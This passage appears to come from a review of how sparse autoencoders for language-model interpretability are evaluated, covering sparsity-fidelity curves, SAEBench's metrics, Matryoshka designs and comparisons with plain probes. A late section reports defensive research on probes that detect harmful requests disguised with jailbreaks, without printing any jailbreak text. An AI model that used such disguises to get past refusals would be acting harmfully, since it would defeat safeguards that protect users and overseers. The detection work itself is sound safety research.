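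Gao and colleagues criticised the measure for this reason. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. They proposed reporting this compute figure instead.

### The sparsity-fidelity curve

Because increasing sparsity worsens reconstruction, a fidelity score means little without L0. Researchers usually train several SAEs by the same method at different levels of sparsity and plot fidelity against L0. If one method has better fidelity than another at every L0, it has a better sparsity-fidelity trade-off.

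Researchers used this curve to compare new designs. For example, Gao and colleagues dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the $k$ largest latents for each activation, which lets the researcher set L0 directly. These TopK SAEs had lower error at the same L0 than standard SAEs of the same width. Comparing SAEs of different widths is less fair, because a larger dictionary makes it easier to reach low error with the same number of active latents.

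Developers still publish such curves. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. At L0 targets of 80 and 160, they reported the change in the model's loss and the fraction of variance explained (1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the error from always predicting the average activation). Doubling L0 barely changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's loss, so the shape of the curve depends on which measure of fidelity one plots.

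### Descriptions written and graded by models

Sparsity and reconstruction don't measure whether a person could tell what a latent responds to. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had automated a test of this for single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of what they had in common. It then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of a set of passages. The score, now called simulation, is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

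Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to SAE latents, which scored higher than the baselines they tried. They used a mix of random passages and passages where the latent was most active, which might have made the prediction too easy. Scores were much lower on random passages alone, but the latents still did better than the baselines.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge model has to predict a value for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced tests that need less. They recorded where each latent was active in 10 million tokens of text and had a model describe each latent from 40 short passages. In their detection test, a judge model uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and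 the judge predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

The benchmark SAEBench uses a version of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes its score as

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m=y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the latent is active in passage $m$ and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction. If the judge is right about 11 of 14 passages, the score is 0.79.

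These scores can be high even when the description is bad. Gao and colleagues mention a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" gets a high simulation score because it includes all the cases where the neuron is active. The mistakes would appear only in passages with other uses of "stop", and a random sample contains few such passages. The problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

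Descriptions can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that this tends to happen when they are based only on the most active passages. They also found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the text that activates the latent has no simple pattern, and the latent scored only 0.6 on detection.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how repeatable four such scores are on SAEs for two models. They measured reliability much as Xiao and colleagues define it, but across latents instead of systems. When they drew new example passages from the same texts, detection had a reliability of 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for the other, and simulation had a reliability of about zero. On these two tests, the ten best latents from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another.

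An SAE's average score varies less across texts than the scores of its individual latents. On the smaller model, average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text, though average simulation scores ranged more widely, from 0.567 to 0.705. Differences between SAE designs were mostly small, and which design scored higher depended on the type of score. Comparing averages may still be sound when the texts and judge are the same, but differences between papers may mostly reflect their choice of text.

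*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) evaluates SAE latents without relying on written descriptions of them. It uses the intrusion test, which researchers had earlier applied to sparse word vectors.

### Equal scores, different contents

Two SAEs with the same L0 and reconstruction error may not be equally useful. The extreme case, which Gao and colleagues also noted, is an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1. Such an SAE is useless, and is the counterpart of a word vector with one unit per word. Real SAEs are far narrower, but widening one improves its curve of reconstruction error against L0, and the curve can't show when the extra latents stop being informative.

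Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that the problem also occurs in small dictionaries, using an example with two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A stretches only the first, to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B stretches only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1.

Now train a separate probe on each version to recognise one of the two activations, with a target of 1 for that activation and 0 for the other. The probe is linear and has a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, which keeps its predictions below 1. If the activation has length $t$, the probe's prediction for it is

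$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the predictions are as follows:

| Version | Probe for the first activation | Probe for the second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | .50 | .50 |
| Reconstruction A | .69 | .50 |
| Reconstruction B | .50 | .69 |

Reconstruction A preserves what a probe can read about the second activation, and B preserves what it can read about the first. Both have the same error and sparsity, so these measures can't show which one suits a given purpose.

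The changed predictions in this example are closer to the target of 1. But if the reconstructions shrank an activation to length 0.5 instead, the error and L0 would stay the same and the prediction would drop to .20. A probe with no penalty could undo either change, so the example applies only to probes with a penalty.

Deshpande then tested the idea on GPT-2 small by adding a term to the SAE's training loss that penalises changes in what such probes predict. In three pairs of SAEs with nearly equal error and sparsity, the added term reduced these changes by 10.6% to 11.4%. However, when GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the right name, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 points lower with the new SAEs' reconstructions than with the standard ones'. In a pair of SAEs for another model, probes limited to five latents also did slightly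 worse on the SAE trained with the added term.

SAEs with nearly equal loss recovered can also differ on other tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered of 0.972 and 0.977 for SAEs trained on 5 million and 50 million tokens. But the SAE trained on less data did better on a test for absorption (0.892 against 0.809, where higher is better). Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. The two SAEs also differed somewhat in L0, so this comparison is less exact than Deshpande's.

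### Why the curve remained useful

The curve is still useful. If a reconstruction leaves out information that the model needs, studying its latents cannot fully explain the model's behaviour. Poor fidelity is therefore a good reason to reject an SAE as a general account of a layer, though perhaps not for someone who needs only one good latent.

Deshpande also proves that, for activations of limited size and a fixed penalty, a small enough reconstruction error guarantees a small change in what every such probe predicts. As the error shrinks, two SAEs with equal error can therefore differ less in how they affect these predictions. This possible difference matters because real SAEs still have substantial errors.

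The strongest evidence for judging SAEs by their sparsity-reconstruction curve is that training for sparsity and reconstruction produced interpretable latents. The loss function doesn't measure meaning, yet Bricken and colleagues found many features that people could understand, and Cunningham and colleagues trained latents that were easier to describe than the alternatives. These results support the training objective as a way to find interpretable latents, but they don't show that an SAE with a slightly better curve has better latents.

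### Early alternatives

Gao and colleagues accepted that the curve was not the goal and added measures closer to what people want from an SAE. One used 61 labelled datasets, covering concepts such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each dataset, they trained a separate probe on each latent and kept the best result, assuming that a good SAE should have a latent for each of these concepts. Single latents did better than single positions in the original activations. This is an easier test than comparing them with a probe that uses the whole activation.

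Another measure was whether removing a latent affects only a few of the model's next-token scores. They put the changes in all the scores into a vector and computed

$$\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2$$

where $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $L_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If four scores change by 1 and the rest stay the same, this is (4/2)² = 4, so it works as an effective number of affected tokens. For SAE latents in GPT-2 small, the number was 10% to 14% of the maximum, compared with 60% for single positions in the activations.

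Gao and colleagues also tested how well simple patterns of words could describe when each latent was active. Wider SAEs generally did better on all these measures. Raising L0 improved the probes and concentrated the latents' effects on fewer tokens, but it made the latents harder to describe with word patterns. These gains reversed when L0 came close to the number of dimensions in the activations. They left open which measures best predict success in applications.

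In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) dealt with the missing list of features by choosing models for which they could write one. They used small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. Such a model is never given the board, but a linear probe can read the position from its activations. For chess, the list has 768 entries, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

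They scored more than 500 SAEs for each game in two ways. Coverage takes each entry on the list, finds the single latent that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Board reconstruction uses only latents that are at least 95% precise for some entry and checks how much of the board they recover together. The best results were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess board | Othello coverage | Othello board |
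|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | .11 | .01 | .27 | .08 |
| SAE on the trained model | .48 | .85 | .52 | .95 |
| Linear probes | .98 | .98 | .99 | .99 |

The gap between the two scores shows how the SAEs split information across latents. Suppose three latents each activate on a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no other positions. Each has an F1 of only 0.5, but together they find every such knight. An SAE can therefore represent most of the board without having a separate latent for each combination of piece and square. The linear probes, which were trained on labels, show that nearly all the information was in the activations.

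In these results, the curve helped to find the right range of sparsity. The SAEs with the best coverage and board reconstruction were near its elbow, where adding more active latents stops improving fidelity much. But the curve did not reflect a real difference between SAEs within that range. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered. It is unknown how far this holds for ordinary language, where nobody can list the features.

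Makelov and colleagues tested SAEs on ordinary English, but only on completing sentences about people such as Mary and John. Earlier research had found which parts of GPT-2 small perform this task and what information they use: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order of the two. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary from these three attributes. The direction for "Mary should come next", for example, is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts.

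To change the model's answer from Mary to another name, the researchers subtracted Mary's direction and added the other name's direction. They compared the resulting output with the model's output when given the actual activations from a prompt with the new name. Swapping one direction in the supervised dictionary gave the same prediction more than 80% of the time. Editing latents in SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but it required changing more latents. With SAEs trained on general text, it often required changing 32 or more, and the edits sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction.

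As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with dictionary directions that were random and fixed. These gave about as much control over the model's behavior as the SAEs trained on general text. Yet many latents in the general SAEs had clear interpretations, such as a particular name in a particular position. An interpretable latent may therefore be of little use for changing what the model does.

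The general SAEs may have been poor ones. Makelov and colleagues did not tune them thoroughly, and most recovered between 0.4 and 0.9 of the loss, with the average activation as the baseline. A supervised dictionary also requires knowing beforehand which attributes the model uses, so it can serve as a standard only for tasks researchers already understand well.

Their study also suggests how reconstruction error can favour the wrong latents. Leaving out a smaller signal adds less squared error, even if the model depends on that signal just as much. In one part of GPT-2, the activations contain both names, and both affect the answer. The SAEs learned clear latents for many of the names that should come next but for few of the repeated names, whose directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the stronger signal, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names.

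## SAEBench in 2025: eight measures in place of one curve

In 2024, researchers who looked beyond the sparsity-fidelity curve each used their own SAEs and tests, so their results could not show whether an SAE that did well on one test would also do well on another. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released as a beta in December 2024 and in full in March 2025, applies eight metrics to one large collection of SAEs.

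The collection contains more than 200 SAEs. They cover seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target levels of sparsity, for one middle layer in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in their scores should come from design, width and sparsity. Their L0 values range from about 20 to 1,000, although most researchers stay between 20 and 200.

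The standard SAE, which SAEBench calls ReLU, is the simplest design. BatchTopK SAEs are like TopK SAEs but fix only the average number of active latents, so a complicated activation can use more latents than a simple one. Gated, JumpReLU and P-anneal SAEs are also meant to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design with a different aim, produced the benchmark's most striking results.

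Running all eight metrics on an SAE with 16,000 latents takes a little under two hours on one graphics card, after about two and a half hours of preparation that later runs can reuse.

### Finding a concept in a few latents

Researchers were already using two of the eight metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability. For the latter, SAEBench gives the judge model 14 passages per latent, four chosen because they activate the latent and ten chosen at random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 10/14, or 0.71, so only scores above that are useful for comparing SAEs.

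Sparse probing measures how well single latents match concepts that people can name. For Amazon reviews labeled positive or negative, for example, SAEBench runs each review through the model and the SAE, averages each latent's activity over the review, and picks the latent whose average differs most between the two groups. It then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone and scores it on new reviews. The full metric covers 35 yes-or-no classifications from five datasets, on professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. SAEBench also reports results for the best two and the best five latents, since a model may spread a concept over several directions.

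A latent can appear to stand for a concept and still miss obvious cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that identified words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short". A probe on the model's activations classified that word correctly. Another latent was active on forms of "short" and had absorbed the general feature. Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

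Training for sparsity encourages absorption. The word "short" always begins with S, so an SAE with separate latents for the word and the letter has to activate both. If the "short" latent's direction also includes "starts with S", the SAE can leave the letter latent off and reconstruct the activation just as well with one latent. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case where one feature occurs only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

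To measure absorption, SAEBench trains a probe for each first letter and finds the main latents for that letter. For each word, let $m$ be the amount that the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, and $o$ the amount that other latents contribute. If the main latents fall short of what the original activation contains, the word's absorption score is

$$\frac{o}{o+m}$$

If the main latents contribute 1 and the other latents contribute 3, the absorption score is 0.75. SAEBench averages this score over all words the probe classifies correctly and reports 1 minus the average, so a high reported value means little absorption.

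The original metric counted a case as absorption only if the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. SAEBench also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. But under its published settings, any other active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction counts as absorbing, so some of the measured absorption may be chance overlap between directions.

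### Editing a fact or a subject

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interpretability methods can change one fact a model gives about something without changing others. For example, a researcher might try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

In SAEBench's version of RAVEL, the SAE encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model then continues prompts about Paris using the edited activation. The cause score is the share of prompts on which the intended attribute changes to Tokyo's value, and the isolation score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two, and a high score means different attributes have different latents.

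This average also has a high baseline of 0.5, because copying nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. For comparison, a supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues trained for the task scored 0.87, and Chanin later measured about 0.71 for one of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can be used to remove a model's knowledge of one hazardous subject while keeping the rest. SAEBench finds latents that are often active on texts about the subject but rarely on general text, then suppresses them whenever they activate. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subject and on unrelated ones, such as American history. SAEBench tries several settings and, among those that preserve more than 99% accuracy on unrelated questions the model could already answer, picks the one that lowers accuracy on the hazardous subject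 most. A high score means that the model lost the hazardous knowledge with almost no side effects. The metric covers a single subject because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets.

### Deleting a concept from a classifier

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) began as an application of SAEs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. They inspected the 67 SAE latents that mattered most to the classifier, judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and set those to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, compared with 93.0% for a classifier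 trained on balanced data.

SCR expresses such a result as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}}-A_{\text{before}}}=\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}\approx 0.86$$

A high score means that a few latents contain most of the information the classifier uses about gender and little of what it uses about profession.

The original method was attractive because it required no data in which gender and profession vary separately. A person could recognise the unwanted latents by looking at them. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure to make it a metric. SAEBench trains a probe for gender and deletes the latents that contribute most to it, usually 20. This is much faster, and filtering the latents with a language model as judge gave similar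 scores (a correlation of 0.81). But the automated version compares SAEs on a task that can be done without one, because anyone with the data to train a separate gender probe could use it to train a fair classifier directly.

SCR needs datasets with two labels that a researcher can deliberately correlate, and few datasets have them. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), from the same 2024 paper, works with any dataset that has several classes. SAEBench trains one probe per class, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. It then deletes the latents that matter most to one class and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before the deletion and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after deleting the latents for class $i$, then

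$$\mathrm{TPP}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

Suppose deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average. If the other professions give the same result, TPP is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18. A high score means each class depends on its own small set of latents.

Both metrics set latents to zero instead of pushing them to new values. Pushing one or two latents hard can often change a model's output, even if many more carry the concept. Setting latents to zero removes the concept only if they include nearly all of those that carry it, so it is a stricter test of whether the SAE has concentrated the concept in a few latents. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues recommended both metrics only as additional evidence within a broader suite, partly because people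 had chosen the concepts and a model may not use the same ones. Chanin later found both metrics unreliable at their usual settings.

### How extrinsic the metrics are

The table lists the eight metrics roughly from the most intrinsic to the most extrinsic:

| Metric | What SAEBench scores | Practical value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model's predictions from reconstructed activations | None beyond checking the SAE |
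| Automated interpretability | A judge's predictions from descriptions of latents | Descriptions that researchers may read |
| Absorption | Contributions of latents to first-letter directions | None beyond detecting one fault |
| Sparse probing | A classifier that uses one latent | A simple classifier |
| TPP | Damage to a set of probes | None beyond checking the SAE |
| RAVEL | The model's answers after an edit | Evidence that someone can edit one fact at a time |
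| SCR | A classifier after the removal of a bias | A fairer classifier |
| Unlearning | The model's answers after an edit | A model without some hazardous knowledge |

Only SCR and unlearning produce a result that someone might want for its own sake, and SCR in its automated form barely qualifies. Karvonen and colleagues consider most of the tasks relevant to existing problems, but they describe absorption and sparse probing as diagnostic. They also acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several tasks. SAEBench is therefore mainly a set of tests on concepts with known labels. This is an advance on L0 and reconstruction error, which involve no concepts, but it provides much less evidence about applications than the phrase "downstream tasks" suggests.

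### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed an SAE to reduce absorption. They named it after Russian nesting dolls because its dictionary contains smaller dictionaries. With 65,536 latents in total, the first 2,048 have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720, and finally the whole dictionary. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the training loss is the sum of all five errors:

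$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of five sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

A small example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The general latent belongs to the inner dictionary, and the "short" latent only to the outer one. The SAE has two ways to represent the word:

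| Solution | Active latents | Squared error, whole dictionary | Squared error, inner dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents active | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short" absorbs "starts with S" | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE trains only on the error of the whole dictionary. That error is zero with or without absorption, so the pressure for sparsity favours absorption. A Matryoshka SAE also trains on the error of an inner dictionary, which can't use the "short" latent, so turning off the general latent doubles that error.

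Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, and needed one latent per first letter on average instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with BatchTopK's 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next.

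### Results across the collection

Karvonen and colleagues focus on the SAEs with 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 below 100, the designs rank on the sparsity-fidelity curve, from best to worst, as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But according to the paper, Matryoshka SAEs in the usual range of sparsity are best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On SCR and absorption, they led by around 30% to 40%. The benchmark's website describes them as only near best on sparse probing. The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and at smaller widths it could be small or absent.

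Sparse probing scores fell in a narrow range, so they separated the designs poorly. All the SAEs scored well above 0.65, the result of the same test on single positions in the original activations. ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest on sparse probing, although ReLU did worst on loss recovered and trailed every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

Width and sparsity also affected the metrics in different ways. The table gives the usual pattern for designs other than Matryoshka:

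| Metric | Effect of a wider dictionary | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Low |
| Absorption | Worse | High |
| Sparse probing | Little difference | Moderate |
| SCR | Worse | Moderate |
| TPP | Worse | High |

Choosing an SAE's width by reconstruction always means choosing the widest, which is usually the worst for removing a concept by deleting a few latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because wide SAEs split concepts. A small SAE may have one latent for punctuation, while a large one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, so deleting 20 latents removes less of the concept. Matryoshka SAEs keep the general latents. As they got wider, their SCR scores usually improved and their absorption scores worsened only slightly.

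A simpler explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller fraction of a larger dictionary. To test this, the researchers repeated SCR, deleting between 5 and 500 latents. Most designs still did worse when they were wider, although ReLU improved. The widest SAEs may also have needed more training data, since SAEs of every width had the same amount.

The effect of width has broader support than the comparison of designs. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs, at widths from 16,000 to a million latents. Across three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three of the larger Gemma-2-9B, wider SAEs had better reconstruction and descriptions but worse absorption, SCR and TPP scores. All of these SAEs use the JumpReLU design, so the results don't establish whether Matryoshka's advantage holds as widely.

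No single L0 was best on every measure. TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. But this doesn't explain why SCR, which deletes latents in much the same way as TPP, did best between about 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. A researcher with a single purpose may do better with a different L0, for example a lower one if people will read the latents' descriptions.

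On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, reconstruction followed the same trends, but Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the metric to work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Even if it is correct, the evidence for the advantage on SCR comes from only one layer of one model.

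The comparison of designs also depends on training quality. In the beta version, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the researchers improved their training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. On the website, they suggest that the earlier result came from many dead latents, which never become active.

### Whether a better curve means a better SAE

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on proxy metrics do not reliably lead to better practical performance. Their evidence is good if "performance" means scores on their other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs do worse on the curve than four other designs but better on most of the tests with labelled concepts. Widening a dictionary improves the curve but usually worsens absorption and SCR. P-anneal SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption but lose to them on loss recovered. Several designs developed to improve the curve were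 hard to tell apart on the new metrics.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same disconnect between reconstruction and the quality of the latents in tests on artificial data. In *SynthSAEBench*, they generated activations from a known list of features, so they could check directly whether an SAE had learned them. One design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features.

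The curve did help to reject a poor design, since it ranked ReLU last, as did four of the other metrics. The curve failed when a new design gave up some reconstruction to fix a fault that doesn't show up in reconstruction error. How much the design gave up also depends on how fidelity is measured. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance than BatchTopK SAEs but, at larger L0s, did about as well when the language model made predictions from their reconstructions.

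The evidence is weaker if "practical performance" means success in an application. Matryoshka SAEs did not lead on unlearning, the closest of the eight metrics to a practical use. The five metrics on which they led are not independent confirmations. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the same biographies and Amazon reviews, and the design was meant to fix absorption. Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, which also used SAEBench's metrics, so the two papers largely report the same evidence. The labelled concepts are also broad, such as professions, languages and first letters. A design that protects general latents should do well on those, but might not help much in finding a rare, specific feature.

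To test the metrics, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. On a good metric, the SAEs from the trained model should score higher. They did so clearly on sparse probing and SCR and slightly on automated interpretability, but the SAEs from the random model scored higher on TPP. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because TPP measures losses in probe accuracy and the probes for the random model were less accurate to begin with. Still, an SAE can evidently score high on TPP without having found anything the model learned.

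### Why there is no total score

SAEBench does not combine its metrics into one number. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users care about different things, that the metrics differ in scale and noise, and that any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide important trade-offs.

A plain average gives more weight to measures whose scores vary more. Suppose one SAE has a loss recovered of 0.99 and an SCR of 0.20, and another has 0.97 and 0.35. The second has the higher average, 0.66 against about 0.60, even though it does three times as much damage to the model's predictions.

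Chanin later compared how different metrics rank the same SAEs and found an average rank correlation of 0.44 among four very different SAEs, but only 0.08 among four similar ones. Because the metrics agree so little on similar SAEs, the weight given to each metric would largely determine which version of a single design came out best.

The headline result, that Matryoshka SAEs are best on five of eight metrics, weights every metric equally and ignores the size of each lead. Four of the eight metrics measure disentanglement, so a suite with more tests of reconstruction or description could have produced a different winner from the same SAEs.

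## SAEs against simpler methods on the same tasks

SAEBench ranks SAEs against one another, but someone choosing a method for a task also needs to know whether to use an SAE at all. The best of two hundred SAEs can still do worse than a method that uses none. Similarly, in an experiment by Schnabel and colleagues, plain word counts worked better than all six sets of word vectors for classifying film reviews.

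*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) assembled 113 text-classification datasets to test whether SAEs improve on ordinary probes. Chanin notes that SAEBench has since adopted these datasets to rank SAEs against each other. An SAE that ranks highly in that comparison may still perform worse than an ordinary probe.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because people already use it and SAEs could plausibly help with it. If a few latents represent the concept being probed, a probe trained on only those latents is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small or noisy training set than one trained on the whole activation.

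The datasets ask, for example, whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they trained a logistic regression on latents from Gemma Scope SAEs. They chose the latents as in SAEBench's sparse probing, but used 16 or 128 instead of at most five. The supervised baselines were five kinds of simple classifier trained on the same labels, using the original activation instead of SAE latents. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

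With enough SAEs to try, one will beat the baselines on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they took the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines available and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score.

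With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe won on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can do harm because some of its validation wins are luck. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average at any setting. Nor did they when the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels. (Validation scores are unreliable with wrong labels, so here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

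On eight datasets where the test text was of a different kind from the training text, logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probes. One failure clearly came from a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected that phrase in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French because the latent was not active at all on the French phrase. Nothing in the description indicated this limit.

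Earlier, in 2024, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. Their probe used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, so it could draw on every token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, says that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

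SAEs did help the researchers find faults in datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. By the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the latent matched the corrected labels much more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the latent must have been worse on the correctly labelled ones. Logistic regression could also pick out mislabelled sentences once the researchers thought to look for them.

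### Harmful requests in new disguises

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted to detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to bypass the model's refusals. They expected sparse SAE probes to do well on jailbreaks absent from the training data, because the jailbreak text should not affect a probe built on the right concept.

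The training data had 4,046 examples, including harmless requests made to look harmful, for instance by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with other tricks. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the shifted set. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar new examples, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

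The Gemma Scope SAEs were not trained on the model's side of real conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the rest comes from information the SAE loses in reconstruction, which can have little effect until the data change. On familiar data, an ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but the difference grew to between 0.04 and 0.05 on the shifted set.

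The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because an SAE had helped the researchers clean the data. Early on, they noticed that a latent that responded to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final test. If these had remained, the ordinary probe might have learned them and done worse on the shifted set. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the question marks without the SAE, except by reading through the data. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at which tokens in a large text collection an ordinary probe responds to most.

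### Steering towards a concept

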